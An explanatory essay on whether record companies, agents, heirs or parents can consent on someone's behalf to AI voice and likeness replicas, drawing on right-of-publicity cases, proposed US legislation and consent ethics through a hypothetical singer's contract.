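# Proxy Consent to AI Replicas: When Rights Holders Decide for the Person Copied

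## What it means for someone else to consent to a copy of you

A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance, in which the person seems to do or say something they did not. Permission to make one is often proxy consent, which means it comes from someone other than the person copied (the represented person), such as a record company, film studio, agent, parent, or the heirs of someone who has died. Lawyers, philosophers and performers disagree about when, if ever, proxy consent can substitute for the person's own consent.

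In a hypothetical case, a singer named Ines signs with a record company at twenty-two. The contract gives the company ownership of her recordings and lets it use her name, voice and likeness in connection with them. Fifteen years later, an AI firm wants to offer its customers a voice that sounds like hers and sings any lyrics they type. The firm writes to the record company because it owns the recordings. The record company agrees, sends the files and takes its share of the fee, and Ines learns of the deal from a fan.

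Everybody who signed had the authority to sign something. The difficulty lies in working out what.

### How old recordings become a new voice

In *SoulX-Singer*, Qian, Meng and colleagues (2026) used software to isolate the lead vocals from finished songs, remove the reverberation added in mixing, and transcribe the words and notes with their timing. This gave them about 42,000 hours of clean singing in Mandarin, English and Cantonese. They used it to train a model that sings given lyrics and a melody in the voice from a short reference clip. Because the training covered so much singing, the model can use a clip of someone who was not in the data to produce new songs in her voice without further training.

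The team tried this on 50 such singers and measured the resemblance with speaker-recognition software, where a score of 1 is a perfect match. The model's best scores were 0.92 in Mandarin and 0.91 in English. An earlier system scored 0.81 on the same Mandarin test, so the scores fall within a narrow range, and they don't measure how often the output would fool a listener.

Voice conversion works from a performance instead of a score. Someone else sings the song, and the software keeps the melody but replaces the singer's timbre, the color of the voice, with the target's. *HQ-SVC* (Bai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs no retraining for a new target.

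Much the same holds for faces. *Avatar V* (2026), from the avatar video company HeyGen, describes a system that takes a reference video, from a few seconds to several minutes long, and generates new footage of that person speaking. The model draws on the whole clip, so it can reproduce the person's speech rhythm and habitual small expressions as well as their face. A companion module clones the voice from as little as ten seconds of sound. *AudioLift* (2026) needs only one photograph and an unrelated sound recording to produce a talking or singing head. One of its clips combines a stranger's portrait with a recording of a bass singing an aria from Verdi's *La traviata*. The credits list the photographer, the photograph's copyright license and the audio's license, but they do not name the sitter or mention the sitter's permission.

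Anyone who holds recordings of a person can supply the raw material for a replica. A record company is especially well placed to do this because it often keeps the original sessions, with the vocal on a separate track. But the SoulX-Singer process works on finished songs, so a fan with a download has enough to begin. Ines's company gives the AI firm cleaner files and, more importantly, a signature. In their ethics statement, Qian and colleagues tell users not to impersonate anyone "without authorization", but they don't specify whose authorization is needed.

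### Three permissions under one signature

The AI firm needs permission to copy the recordings, to train a model on them, and to imitate Ines. Deals often bundle these permissions, though one person may not have the right to grant all three.

Copying is the simple one. Copyright gives the owner of a recording control over its reproduction, and here the owner is the company.

Training usually involves copying too, so the copyright owner arguably has a say in it. The singer's stake is different, because training can serve purposes well beyond her own replica. Binker Cosen (2026) notes in *Illusions of Control* that consumer platforms often ask new users for two permissions at once, one to build a replica of the user and one to use the same material to improve the platform's models in general. A user may later want to keep the replica but withdraw the second permission. Some platforms claim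 to allow this, but many others require users to accept both or leave.

The company's position is weakest on imitation. Copyright covers a recording that might be used to make a replica, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) concludes that it does not cover the identity of the person recorded, and that replicating a voice alone would not infringe copyright. A federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 1988, when it allowed the singer Bette Midler's claim against Ford over an advertisement with a soundalike, even though Ford had a license for the song.

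US copyright law goes further and expressly permits a new recording that only imitates the sounds of an old one. Ines's company could not stop a soundalike with its copyright alone, so it is hard to see how it could license one on that basis. It would need her right of publicity, the right under the law of most US states to control commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. Britain has no general right of that kind. According to CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026), copyright there also protects the work but not the identity of the person in it, while performers' rights cover a recorded performance and may not cover a wholly new one in a cloned voice.

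The law professor Jennifer Rothman told Popp in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* that the owner of a photograph or film may alter it and reuse it in new settings, and so already has some control over how the person in it appears to the world. Nobody has settled whether a replica, or the code that generates it, can be copyrighted. If it can, the copyright owner might reproduce it repeatedly without asking the person it imitates.

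Contracts make the line harder to draw. Performers' agreements commonly grant the use of a name, voice and likeness to promote the work, but the U.S. Copyright Office notes that some grant far more, up to exclusive control forever. Bela Lugosi's contract with Universal, which litigation made public, covered his likeness and voice only "in connection with the advertising and exploitation of said photoplay". Ines's contract is similarly limited. On a natural reading, it lets the company put her voice in a trailer for her own album, but it is hard to read it as allowing a synthetic Ines to sing a stranger's lyrics.

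### Five ways the decision can leave her

But suppose someone other than Ines does have the power to permit an imitation. People usually get that power in one of five ways.

The person copied may have sold the rights to her likeness. Such a sale, called an assignment, transfers ownership, so the buyer can decide for its own reasons whether to take her later wishes into account. Rothman worries that studios will require an assignment as a condition of a part in a film, or that managers and agents will ask for one themselves.

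A person who licenses the right to replicate her still owns that right, and the company may act only within the license's limits. But if the license allows sublicensing, the company can pass the permission on to a firm she has never heard of. The end of a license also doesn't undo everything done under it. The U.S. Copyright Office discusses a singer who lets her label use a replica of her voice for a period of years. It recommends that when the period ends, the label should have to stop making new recordings but could keep distributing those it had already made.

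The person copied may have appointed someone to sign replica contracts for her, through an agency agreement or a power of attorney. An agent, unlike a buyer of her rights, is supposed to decide on her behalf, and she can normally dismiss one who does it badly. That protection does little for her if she never learns what the agent has signed. Rothman criticizes the 2025 draft of the NO FAKES Act, a US bill on replicas, because it would let authorized representatives make such contracts without any supervision by the person depicted. CMS reports that the bill was still before the Senate in June 2026.

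If Ines dies, the power to consent may pass to her heirs, or to whoever buys it from them. In 2024, the Copyright Office counted 27 US states that recognized some post-mortem right over a person's likeness. The right lasts 20 years in Virginia but can last indefinitely in Tennessee if someone keeps exploiting it.

If she had been a child, a parent or guardian could have signed for her. School athletes now start to attract recruiters in middle school, and Rothman told Popp that agents might offer their families what looks like a lot of money at the time. If the parents signed, the agent would hold rights over the child's likeness, voice and name long after the child had grown up.

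Medicine has the most developed practice of proxy decisions, but it only partly fits AI replicas. A medical proxy decides because the patient cannot. This is also true of the dead singer and, more or less, the child, but in assignment, licensing and most cases of agency, Ines is alive, competent and able to be asked.

### What consent does, and when it counts

According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a competent adult who consents to an act permits something that would otherwise violate her rights. She waives her claim that others not do it to her. The waiver is limited because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains, a person consents to another's doing a certain thing to her, under a certain description. If Ines agreed to the promotion of her albums, she did not waive any claim about albums she never made.

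For consent to be valid, philosophers usually require that the person be competent, informed and acting voluntarily, and in many settings that she be able to change her mind. Competence is the only one of these conditions that raises no problem here, since Ines was an adult when she signed.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that the person must understand what she is authorizing. Other philosophers, whose arguments the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so someone who skims a contract could still consent to it. Neither position helps the company much if voice cloning was not under consideration when Ines signed. Its best reply is that participants in a drug trial can give valid consent even though nobody yet knows all the side effects, so shared ignorance does not automatically invalidate consent. But a trial participant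 knows that she is entering an experiment and can leave it, whereas Ines thought she was signing a record deal.

Voluntariness is harder to judge. Rothman expects that performers will have to sign away their voices and likenesses to get work. Coercion, as philosophers usually define it, requires a threat to leave someone much worse off than she is now, or than she has a right to be, if she refuses. A company that tells a performer "sign or we sign someone else" makes no such threat, unless it already owed her the contract. Some writers argue that the lack of any decent alternative still undermines consent. But a patient with only one life-saving drug available has no decent alternative either, and nobody thinks her doctor should withhold it. A performer's consent to a hard bargain can therefore be valid, but it is poor evidence of what she would say to this use of her voice if asked about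 it separately.

Participants in medical research can withdraw at any point. According to the encyclopedia, there may be some rights of this sort that people cannot sign away, perhaps including the right to revoke consent to a bodily intrusion. Whether the same is true of the right to revoke consent to the use of one's voice depends on why consent matters. If people own themselves roughly as they own property, selling a voice looks permissible, but a permanent sale looks worse if consent protects a person's sense of her own integrity. That protection may also extend beyond the body. The philosopher Judith Thomson observed that touching someone's shoes without permission is a small trespass even when he is not wearing them.

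Binker Cosen explains that when a platform deletes a replica, it typically disables that one replica and may remove the recordings used to make it. Whatever the recordings contributed to other models may remain, and the user has no good way to check.

Ines's company meets all of these conditions. It is competent, well advised and under no pressure, and it can write itself a termination clause. But it can waive her claim only if she gave it the power to do so, and her decision to give it that power must itself meet the conditions. When a patient has given no one such power, medicine uses other rules. If the patient was once able to decide, the proxy must usually choose what the patient would have chosen, a rule called substituted judgment. A small child has never been able to decide, so the proxy must choose what is best for the child.

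### When their interests part

This matters in practice mainly because intermediaries, the companies, agents and relatives who stand between the represented person and the user of the replica, do not always want what the represented person wants. Simple arithmetic shows when their wishes will differ.

Suppose an AI firm offers a fee *F*, of which the intermediary keeps a share *s* and the singer receives the rest. The intermediary's costs are mostly legal and administrative. The singer's might include lost bookings, or the sum it would take to compensate her for hearing herself sing things she dislikes. The intermediary accepts if *sF* is greater than its costs, but the singer would accept only if (1 − *s*)*F* were greater than hers. The figures below are invented.

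| Deal | Fee *F* | Share *s* | Intermediary's gain | Singer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her voice for customers' songs | 100,000 | 0.75 | 75,000 − 5,000 = 70,000 | 25,000 − 40,000 = −15,000 |
| The same deal, split evenly | 100,000 | 0.5 | 50,000 − 5,000 = 45,000 | 50,000 − 40,000 = 10,000 |
| A Spanish version of her album | 20,000 | 0.75 | 15,000 − 16,000 = −1,000 | 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 |

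In the first deal, the company agrees and Ines is 15,000 worse off. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, because the company does not pay her costs. An even split would fix this, as would any other company share below 60 percent, provided the company still covers its own 5,000.

If the share stays at 0.75 and the fee varies, the company will accept anything above about 6,700, while Ines would want more than 160,000. Between those fees, the company would consent and Ines would refuse, so its consent doesn't show what she would choose. Within this range, if the fee is below 45,000, Ines loses more money than the company gains.

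The third deal fails the other way, because Ines would like to release her album in Spanish in her own cloned voice, but the company refuses because it expects the new version to reduce sales of the old one. In a real case, the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech was limited by a stroke, used generative AI to release his first song in more than a decade. A rights holder with a back catalog to protect could veto a project like that for reasons unrelated to the singer. In the invented case, Ines and the company could still save the deal if they talked to each other, since she gains 4,000 and could give up a little over 1,000 of it to get the company to agree.

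The model assumes that the fee and the costs are known at signing, but a replica can produce new material for years, in settings nobody priced. The model also omits other singers who lose work and listeners who mistake the replica for the real singer. For a dead singer, the last column means very little because her share goes to someone else.

It also assumes that every objection has a price. Ines might refuse to sing for a political party or appear in pornography whatever the fee. In that case, no figure can be entered as her cost, and no split would make the deal acceptable to her. The company can't learn of such an objection from its own accounts, so somebody has to ask her.

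## The view that the rights holder's permission is enough

On one view, nobody needs to ask Ines before replicating her voice if the company holds the right to replicate it and gives permission. On this view, the right is property, and its current owner decides what to do with it. If Ines sold the right, or gave the company power to license it, the company's permission is as good as hers. In US law, this view goes back to a lawsuit between two chewing gum makers.

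### Haelan v. Topps

In the early 1950s Haelan Laboratories, then called Bowman Gum, used pictures of baseball players to sell gum. According to the trial ruling, the Eastern District of New York's *Bowman Gum v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1952), the company had contracts in which 340 major league players promised, for limited periods, not to give any other gum maker the same rights. Its rival Topps used pictures of some of the same players anyway. Topps had signed some of them through its own agent. Others had signed with Russell Publishing, an independent firm, which then assigned their contracts to Topps.

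Topps argued that Haelan had no right it could enforce against Topps. New York law let a person object to the commercial use of his picture without his consent, but this was a right of privacy, which he could not transfer. A player who signed with Haelan had therefore only promised not to sue Haelan, which gave the company no claim against anyone else. Another federal appeals court had reasoned similarly in a 1935 case about players' signatures on baseball bats. "Fame is not merchandise," the court wrote, in a passage that the law professor Robert Merges quotes at length in *Restitution, Property, and the Right of Publicity* (2019).

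The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, disagreed in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953). Judge Jerome Frank first reasoned that even if the players had only waived a right to sue, Topps could not lawfully induce them to break their promises to Haelan. That reasoning covered the contracts obtained by Topps's own agent, but not the Russell contracts, because Russell had induced the players to sign those. To give Haelan a claim over the Russell contracts, the court had to find that Haelan held a right it could enforce against someone with whom it had no contract.

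The court held that a man has "a right in the publicity value of his photograph", separate from his right of privacy, and that he can grant it exclusively to someone else without also transferring a business. Frank called this a right of publicity. He reasoned that many actors and ballplayers do not mind appearing in advertisements but would mind not being paid, and that the right would usually earn them nothing unless they could promise an advertiser exclusive use of their picture.

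Only two of the three judges endorsed the new right, and no player was a party to the case. Some players had agreed to let Haelan use their pictures and later made a similar agreement with Topps or Russell. The court ruled that the later agreement was invalid while Haelan's exclusive grant lasted, so a rights holder's claim prevailed over the player's most recent choice. But that choice was between two gum companies, and Haelan's contracts covered only gum, for a limited time. Nobody in the case had tried to buy a player's likeness for every purpose and forever.

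### Why a sale might settle the matter

The classic case for a transferable right appeared a year later in *The Right of Publicity*, by Melville Nimmer, a lawyer at Paramount Pictures. Nimmer (1954) argued that the law should let people control and profit from the commercial value of a name or picture, whether they had "created or purchased" that value. A buyer would therefore have the same right as the original owner. Nimmer also wanted the right to cover famous animals, so that the owner of the film dog Lassie could stop a dog food company from using her name without a license. He thought the right protected a valuable asset, regardless of anyone's feelings about being depicted.

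Those who defend such transfers today often appeal to the seller's freedom. In 2024 a US senator asked whether people should need a lawyer or union membership to license their digital likeness. Sheffner (2024), in *Responses by Ben Sheffner to Questions from Senator Thom Tillis*, answered no for the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios. He wrote that novelists license film rights and songwriters license songs without any such rule, and that the law lets people buy a house or join the army without a lawyer. He was discussing licenses, but the same reasoning applies to outright sales. When the U.S. Copyright Office recommended banning outright assignment of replica rights, Skadden's *Copyright Office Advocates for Federal ‘Digital Replica’ Law* (2024) remarked that the ban would seemingly take away people's right to decide for themselves.

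A ban on selling the right forever can also keep a person from raising money she needs now. Suppose a singer's replica would earn 10,000 a year indefinitely, and a buyer discounts future income at 5 percent a year. The buyer would pay up to 200,000 for the right forever, but only about 77,000 for a ten-year license. If the law limits her to ten years, a singer who needs 150,000 now, say for medical treatment, cannot raise it this way. She keeps the right after the license ends, which is worth about 123,000 in today's money, and can license it again then. The limit therefore mostly delays her income rather than reducing it, but the delay still leaves her without the money she needs this year.

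The argument from earlier consent is a reply to the complaint that Ines never agreed to the replica. On this account, she agreed when she signed. If her contract gave the company the power to authorize replicas, the company's later permission carries out her own decision. It makes no difference that she would refuse today, because a promise that lapsed whenever she changed her mind would be worth little to a buyer. The players who signed twice were in that position. This is the strongest of the arguments when the original grant plainly covered replicas, but it has almost no force otherwise.

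Others defend the right as a reward for investment. Nimmer thought it a first principle of law that people are entitled to the fruit of their labor. Moldawer's *From Now to Eternity* quotes Chief Justice Rose Bird of California, who wrote in the Lugosi case that protecting the economic value of an identity gives people a powerful incentive to develop the skills that bring fame. Moldawer herself thinks the right has grown far too large. The investment argument can favor companies as well as performers, since companies also invest in careers. Nimmer cites a 1934 ruling that the radio announcer Graham McNamee and his network, NBC, had together made the name "Graham" valuable, and that NBC could own the rights in it.

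But the incentive argument supports an exclusive right more clearly than it supports letting someone else exercise it. It is also weak for careers that began before voice cloning, since singers in 1990 were not practicing in the hope of licensing a replica. In *Whose Who?*, Haemmerli (1999) argues that basing the right on labor leaves it open to attack by critics who want celebrity images to circulate freely, and she proposes a Kantian basis instead. If the right protects the person rather than the product of their work, it is less obvious that the person can sell it like a product.

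### One office to ask, and one to sue

The practical arguments concern efficiency. When the baseball case went back to the trial court, the Eastern District of New York noted in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum Co* (1953) that there were thousands of contracts to examine, covering more than five hundred players, many of whom had as many as six. Merges argues that a company standing between the players and the public can gather the rights to many images, print the cards and pursue copyists far more efficiently than the players could.

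A card company has reason to want the rights holder's permission to be enough, because it sells sets. If it needed all of 500 players, and each independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, it would get the full set less than 1 percent of the time (0.99<sup>500</sup> is about 0.007). A voice service has an easier task because it can open with 400 singers and add the rest later. A studio that wants to dub a whole film in the cast's own cloned voices has the same problem as the card company, since it needs every actor to agree.

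A single licensor would reduce the cost of finding people and agreeing on terms, but that does not mean the licensor should also make the decision. An office that kept the addresses and handled the paperwork could forward each request to the singer. This would cost more than having the office decide for her, but much less than making every AI firm look for her itself.

Policing works similarly. Merges explains that before 1953, a card company whose player had signed with a rival could do little but sue the player, who probably couldn't pay. (The highest baseball salary in 1953 was $85,000.) To keep its exclusive set, the company would have needed an injunction against every player in the league. A property right let it sue the rival directly. Record companies make a similar argument about fakes. Universal Music told the U.S. Copyright Office that replica rights should be open to assignment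 or licensing "so that enforcement may be delegated". Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music, gave the Senate the example of unauthorized material by the singer FKA twigs, and said fighting it state by state would be "untenable".

A performer could give a company the power to stop unauthorized replicas while keeping the power to authorize new ones. A large company can surely remove more fakes than a singer working alone, but it doesn't need the power to authorize replicas to do that. FKA twigs told the Senate that there should be no opportunity to license these rights in perpetuity. She can hold that view and still want her label to take down fakes.

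### Who holds the view now

Its supporters come mainly from businesses that acquire or license such rights. For example, the International Trademark Association wants replica rights to be "freely transferable, licensable and descendible". Investment lawyers focus on what a buyer would get. In *The Next Music Asset*, Fohrman and Mestel (2026) ask whether voices and likenesses might become an asset class alongside songs and recordings. They do not argue that ownership settles the ethics of consent, and they warn lenders not to assume that these rights work like copyrights.

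A qualified version of this view has gained ground, with support from labor as well as business. Bennett (2026), general counsel of SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and other performers, defends licensing in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound*. He says that the market for voices and likenesses has worked for decades, but that generative AI calls for new limits. Under the bill he supports, a license would need the person's written consent, a specific description of the intended use and a limited term. A company could still make new recordings without asking the person about each one, but only for the kinds of use she had approved and until the term ended.

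The studios back the same bill. In its *MPA Statement on Senate Judiciary Committee Advancing the NO FAKES Act* (2026), the Motion Picture Association welcomed the committee's unanimous vote for the bill on June 18, 2026. Fohrman and Mestel note that the 2025 text restricts assignment during a person's lifetime, so they expect the money to come mainly from licenses and from rights that survive death.

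### Three objections and their replies

*People who signed old contracts could not foresee voice cloning.* A singer who signed a broad grant of rights in 1995 was not deciding whether software should sing in her voice. Defenders of the view reply that people often sell things without knowing how they will later be used, and that a farmer who sells a field doesn't get it back when a railway makes it valuable.

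Nimmer offers some legal support for this view, although he wavers. A performer named Gautier presented an animal act at half-time before 35,000 football spectators, and lost his privacy claim when the act appeared on television. Nimmer thought it harsh to conclude that Gautier had given up any right to profit from the broadcast. Yet he suggests in a footnote that an employee who reserves no rights might be treated as having let his employer show the performance in any medium. Even that rule would not cover a replica's new performances, because it applies only to the performance the employee gave.

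The reply therefore works only if the contract's wording covers new performances made with future technology, which a narrow contract like Ines's does not. Fohrman and Mestel tell buyers to check whether older agreements address AI and whether earlier licenses cover training, synthesis or dubbing. Buyers would have little need to check if a general grant of rights were always enough.

*Many signers had little bargaining power.* The U.S. Copyright Office worries that someone may lose control of her persona for a long time because of a decision she made early in her career. It would allow licenses but limit them to perhaps five or ten years, with an exception for union agreements. Sheffner replies that the law already trusts adults with much larger decisions than licensing a replica. Besides the house and the army, he mentions making a will and adopting a child.

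His four examples support letting people sign without a lawyer, but they give little support to letting a twenty-two-year-old sign away her voice for good. People can revoke a will until they die, enlistment runs for a fixed term, and a court has to approve an adoption. Selling a house is the only one of the four that is both permanent and largely unsupervised, and the seller can move elsewhere.

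*A later buyer never dealt with the person.* Ines may have trusted the people who signed her, but they may since have sold the company to an investment fund. Merges answers that a property right exists partly to make such dealings possible. The buyer needs no relationship with the singer because it takes over a defined right, along with its limits. If her contract forbids political uses, the fund must respect that. The Second Circuit did not object to Topps holding second-hand contracts as such, but those contracts failed where Haelan's earlier exclusive rights were still in force.

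That answer works well for written limits but poorly for those nobody thought to write down because the singer knew the people at the company and could call them. The new owner inherits the document but doesn't know the singer, and it may license replicas that the old managers would have been embarrassed to propose.

### What an AI service would check

If the rights holder's permission is enough, an AI service needs to verify only that it is dealing with the rights holder. Lawyers call this checking the chain of title, the series of documents through which a right passed from its first owner to the present one. The service would start with the agreement Ines signed and confirm that it covers replicas of her voice. It would then trace every later sale or license, check that none had expired, and make sure no earlier exclusive grant conflicted with them. Fohrman and Mestel's list for investors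 also includes a search for any approval or revocation rights Ines kept.

For a dead performer, permission has to come from the heirs or whoever bought the rights from them. A 2024 California statute, quoted in *From Merchandise to Movies* (Sheffner, 2026), already requires prior consent from "the relevant right holder" before anyone uses a replica of a dead person in a film or sound recording, with exceptions for uses such as satire and criticism.

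Ines's record company would fail this check at the first document because her contract never gave it the right to license an imitation. If she had assigned all rights in her voice without reservation, the company would pass, and the service could go ahead even if she had written to the service that morning to object. Under Bennett's version, the service would also have to compare the proposed use with her written description and check the date.

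## The view that only the person copied can consent

On the opposite view, no contract can entitle an AI service to ignore Ines's objection. She may permit particular uses of her voice, but she cannot give anyone else the power to permit them, just as she cannot sell her vote.

Rothman (2012) defends this view most fully in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity*. She starts from the conflict of interest between the person copied and the rights holder, which courts had mostly overlooked.

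### What a buyer would control

One of Rothman's main examples is an attempt to collect a debt from the former football star O. J. Simpson. A civil court held him liable for the deaths of Ronald Goldman and Nicole Brown Simpson and ordered him to pay $33.5 million, which he vowed never to do. Goldman's estate asked a California court to transfer Simpson's right of publicity to it. In 2006 the judge refused, comparing the transfer to "involuntary servitude". If the right were ordinary property, the request should have succeeded, as a similar request for the copyright in Simpson's book did.

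If the Goldmans had acquired the right, they could have sold mugs with Simpson's photograph and the words "I Did It", or made a digital Simpson endorse products. They might also have kept Simpson himself off television. Few people will feel sorry for Simpson, but anyone who bought the right from a singer with no debts would get the same powers.

Rothman argues that whoever controls a person's public identity controls some of what she seems to say and whom she seems to support. Suppose a company owned the actor James Franco's right of publicity. It could stop him from praising a yogurt he likes, even unpaid, and put his face in an advertisement for an oil company he objects to, though Rothman admits that federal rules on endorsements might require his approval for the advertisement. The company would hold part of his freedom of speech and association, and US law lets people waive those freedoms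 for limited purposes but not transfer them. A civil servant, for example, accepts limits on what she says while she has the job, but her employer does not own her right to speak. Rothman thinks a person can likewise waive her claim against a particular use of her face without transferring the claim.

She also argues that nobody can really separate an identity from its owner. After a scandal involving the golfer Tiger Woods, many sponsors dropped him from their advertisements, and he quickly lost much of his commercial value. If an outside company had owned his right of publicity, Woods could have ruined its property through his conduct, and the company could have damaged his career by the way it used his face.

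That argument is weaker, because the value of many assets depends on how the seller behaves after the sale. A songwriter's catalog may lose value if he disgraces himself, yet songwriters still sell their catalogs. Mutual dependence makes a sale risky for both sides, but not impossible. The argument about speech is harder to answer, because the buyer of a catalog cannot make the songwriter appear to say anything new.

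Rothman adds that the usual reasons for having a right of publicity concern the person copied. A permanent transfer defeats the right's purpose if the right exists to protect her autonomy, and serves it poorly if the right exists to reward her work, because later profits go mainly to the buyer. Treating the right as property doesn't change this, since the autonomy-based right that Haemmerli proposes is also property.

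Melissa Jacoby and Diane Zimmerman, by contrast, would accept the transfer of a bankrupt celebrity's publicity right to creditors. They think that commercial endorsements don't involve a person's deepest beliefs, and that the burden is passive because the celebrity doesn't have to do any work. Rothman replies that an actress who lost her right this way might get no work, since a studio would need the new owner's permission to film her. She also doubts that audiences can still tell a passive use of someone's image from a performance.

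### What replicas add

The burden was easier to call passive when the owner of a picture could only reuse the picture. In 1983 New York's highest court rejected a claim by the actress Brooke Shields against a photographer who had taken nude pictures of her when she was a child. She had to get permission to print them in her own autobiography. But the photographer could only show what had happened in front of his camera, while a replica would have let him show her doing things she never did.

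Permission to "use my voice" covers every sentence that anyone might type, and a replica can quickly go beyond what people had in mind. Mundy-Jackson (2026), in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, recounts that the rock band No Doubt let the game company Activision capture its members' likenesses for use with No Doubt songs in *Band Hero*. The members sued after learning that players could make their avatars perform any song in the game. In 2011 a California appeals court rejected Activision's free speech defense because the avatars were exact depictions of the band doing what had made it famous. The members were established performers who had agreed to the replicas themselves, for a stated purpose, and the company still used the replicas for something else.

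A defender of broad permissions could answer that people often authorize words they haven't heard, as anyone who hires a spokesman does. But listeners know that a spokesman is someone else, and his employer can correct or dismiss him. Listeners may take a good replica's words for the person's own. The argument from unforeseen speech is therefore strongest when the replica passes for the real person and she has no way to stop it. A clear label or a right to withdraw consent would weaken the argument.

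The problem is worse when someone else exclusively owns a person's voice and likeness. In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, a statement to a congressional subcommittee, Rothman (2024) asked members to imagine that Taylor Swift's first record label, Big Machine, had acquired her voice and likeness forever. The label could release new songs in her voice, send a hologram of her on tour, and sue her for using her own voice on a new record. Rothman would ban such transfers and allow licenses only for specific performances or sets of performances. The person would keep "ongoing control over the words and actions of their computer-generated self".

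Copyright might offer a way around a ban on transferring the right of publicity. *Copyrighting People* (Rothman, 2024) describes how the visual effects company Metaphysic applied to register its founder's digital replica with the U.S. Copyright Office. Metaphysic has proposed doing the same for its clients, who include Tom Hanks and Eminem, and says this could protect them from people who copy them. Rothman accepts that copyright can protect people, but warns that it can also let someone else control and silence them. Courts decide infringement partly by asking whether two works are substantially similar, and two accurate recordings of the same person are likely to be. A company that owned the copyright in Ines's replica might accuse her of copying it in her next video. The danger seems greater for video than for sound recordings, which US copyright law allows others to imitate.

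### Licenses that never end

Mundy-Jackson, a law student when he wrote his article, applies the view to contracts that people have already signed. Contestants on the television show *America's Got Talent*, for instance, give the producers permanent rights in their likenesses, including in media not yet invented. He argues that courts should not let companies use such agreements to generate AI performances unless a legislature allows it.

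Mundy-Jackson's central comparison is with specific performance, a court order that makes someone do what she promised. A court may order a farmer to hand over a farm he has sold, but it will not order a singer who breaks her contract to sing. She may owe damages, but an order to perform would come too close to forced labor. A replica lets the company have the performance anyway. Mundy-Jackson argues that if a court would not make an actor appear in a commercial, it should not let the company achieve the same thing with software.

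The comparison holds only in part. The rule against ordering a performance protects the singer from having to work and from having to express something against her will. A replica requires no work from her, so only the second protection is relevant to replicas.

The cases also differ in who has to go to court. A company that wants specific performance must ask for an order, but a company with a replica already has what it wants, so Ines would have to sue. The company would cite its license as a defense. To protect her, the court would have to disregard a signed permission, which is a bigger step than refusing to order performance.

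Mundy-Jackson presents this as judicial caution, modeled on a 1990 California Supreme Court case. A doctor had turned cells from a patient named Moore into a profitable patented cell line without telling him. The court declined to let Moore sue as the owner of the cells and left the question to the legislature. But its caution benefited the people who were already using the cells. A cautious court could just as easily leave a replica license in force until the legislature acted.

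Mundy-Jackson's case is most convincing for contracts that predate generative AI, and less so for a well-advised actor who signs a license today that names replicas and describes their uses. He would still be wary, partly because another company might later acquire the license. He also expects the public to believe that the actor gave the performance. A court could address those problems by restricting resale and requiring labels, without refusing to enforce the whole contract.

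### Germany and France

Continental European law offers a way for people to transfer the economic part of the right while keeping the personal part. It has long done something similar in copyright. Rothman notes that some countries let authors sell the economic rights in their work but not their moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author.

The leading German decision on personality rights concerns the actress Marlene Dietrich, who died in 1992. The producer of a musical about her life licensed her name and picture for merchandise, including a special edition of a car, and her daughter and sole heir sued. In December 1999 the Federal Court of Justice held that the right of personality protects commercial interests as well as personal ones. The commercial part passes to the heirs, who can claim damages for unauthorized use. The personal part does not pass to them as property,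 although close relatives can still defend the dead person's dignity.

The court also held that heirs must exercise the commercial part in line with the dead person's express or presumed wishes. Dietrich's daughter was therefore entitled to compensation but was not completely free to decide. Because the case concerned inheritance, it did not settle how far a living person could sell the commercial part.

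French courts also enforce contracts over a person's image. In 2008 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld one that set clear limits on how long, where and in which media the image could be used.

Rothman doubts that anyone can divide an identity in this way. A face or voice stays attached to its owner, unlike a finished novel, which exists apart from its author. Every song by Ines's replica would both earn money and present words as hers. To protect the personal part, she would need a veto over individual uses, so a buyer of the commercial part would get only the income from uses she accepted. She could still sell the right to that income, but it would be worth less than full control.

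### What the view costs

Many adults would consider it paternalistic to forbid the sale. Rothman told Congress that she would not allow it even if an eighteen-year-old had the best lawyers and wisdom beyond her years. In the 2012 article she draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought that nobody could use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because "it is not freedom to be allowed to alienate his freedom." But slavery is much worse, as Rothman acknowledges. A slave loses nearly every later choice, whereas Ines would lose control over the use of her voice and likeness.

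A better reply is that the sale harms other people, who can no longer tell what Ines really said. This reason doesn't assume that she is a poor judge of her own interests. But labeling the replicas would prevent much of that harm, so stopping a well-advised, retiring newsreader from selling her voice for labeled replicas is still open to the charge of paternalism.

The ban also limits how people can raise money on their fame. Rothman answers that performers can earn fees without assigning their rights. In *The Right of Publicity's Intellectual Property Turn* (2019), she found that the older right of privacy already let public figures collect damages for unauthorized commercial uses of their identities. Nobody could transfer that right, which she counts as one of its advantages.

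Mundy-Jackson points to American college athletes, who for years could not profit from their own names and images. After the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs college sport, relaxed its restrictions, a market developed that was worth up to $1 billion by 2023, according to one estimate. This shows how much people can earn when they control their own licenses. It is weaker evidence of what the athletes could have got by selling their rights outright, because they had never been able to offer those rights to competing buyers.

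None of this helps someone who needs a large sum at once, like the singer who needs 150,000 for medical treatment. A law that stopped her from selling the power to decide could still let her sell the income from uses she approves. If a buyer expected her to approve uses worth 6,000 of the 10,000 her replica could earn each year, that income would be worth 120,000 at the same 5 percent discount rate. This is more than the 77,000 she could get for a ten-year license, but still less than she needs. The buyer would also worry that she would have no reason to approve anything once paid, and would probably offer less or leave her a share of the income.

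A rule that stops a singer from selling the right to her voice also stops a bank from taking it. Rothman points out that if the right is freely transferable, creditors and former spouses should be able to claim it too. A legislature could permit voluntary sales and forbid forced ones, but a bank might then pressure a singer into a sale that counts as voluntary.

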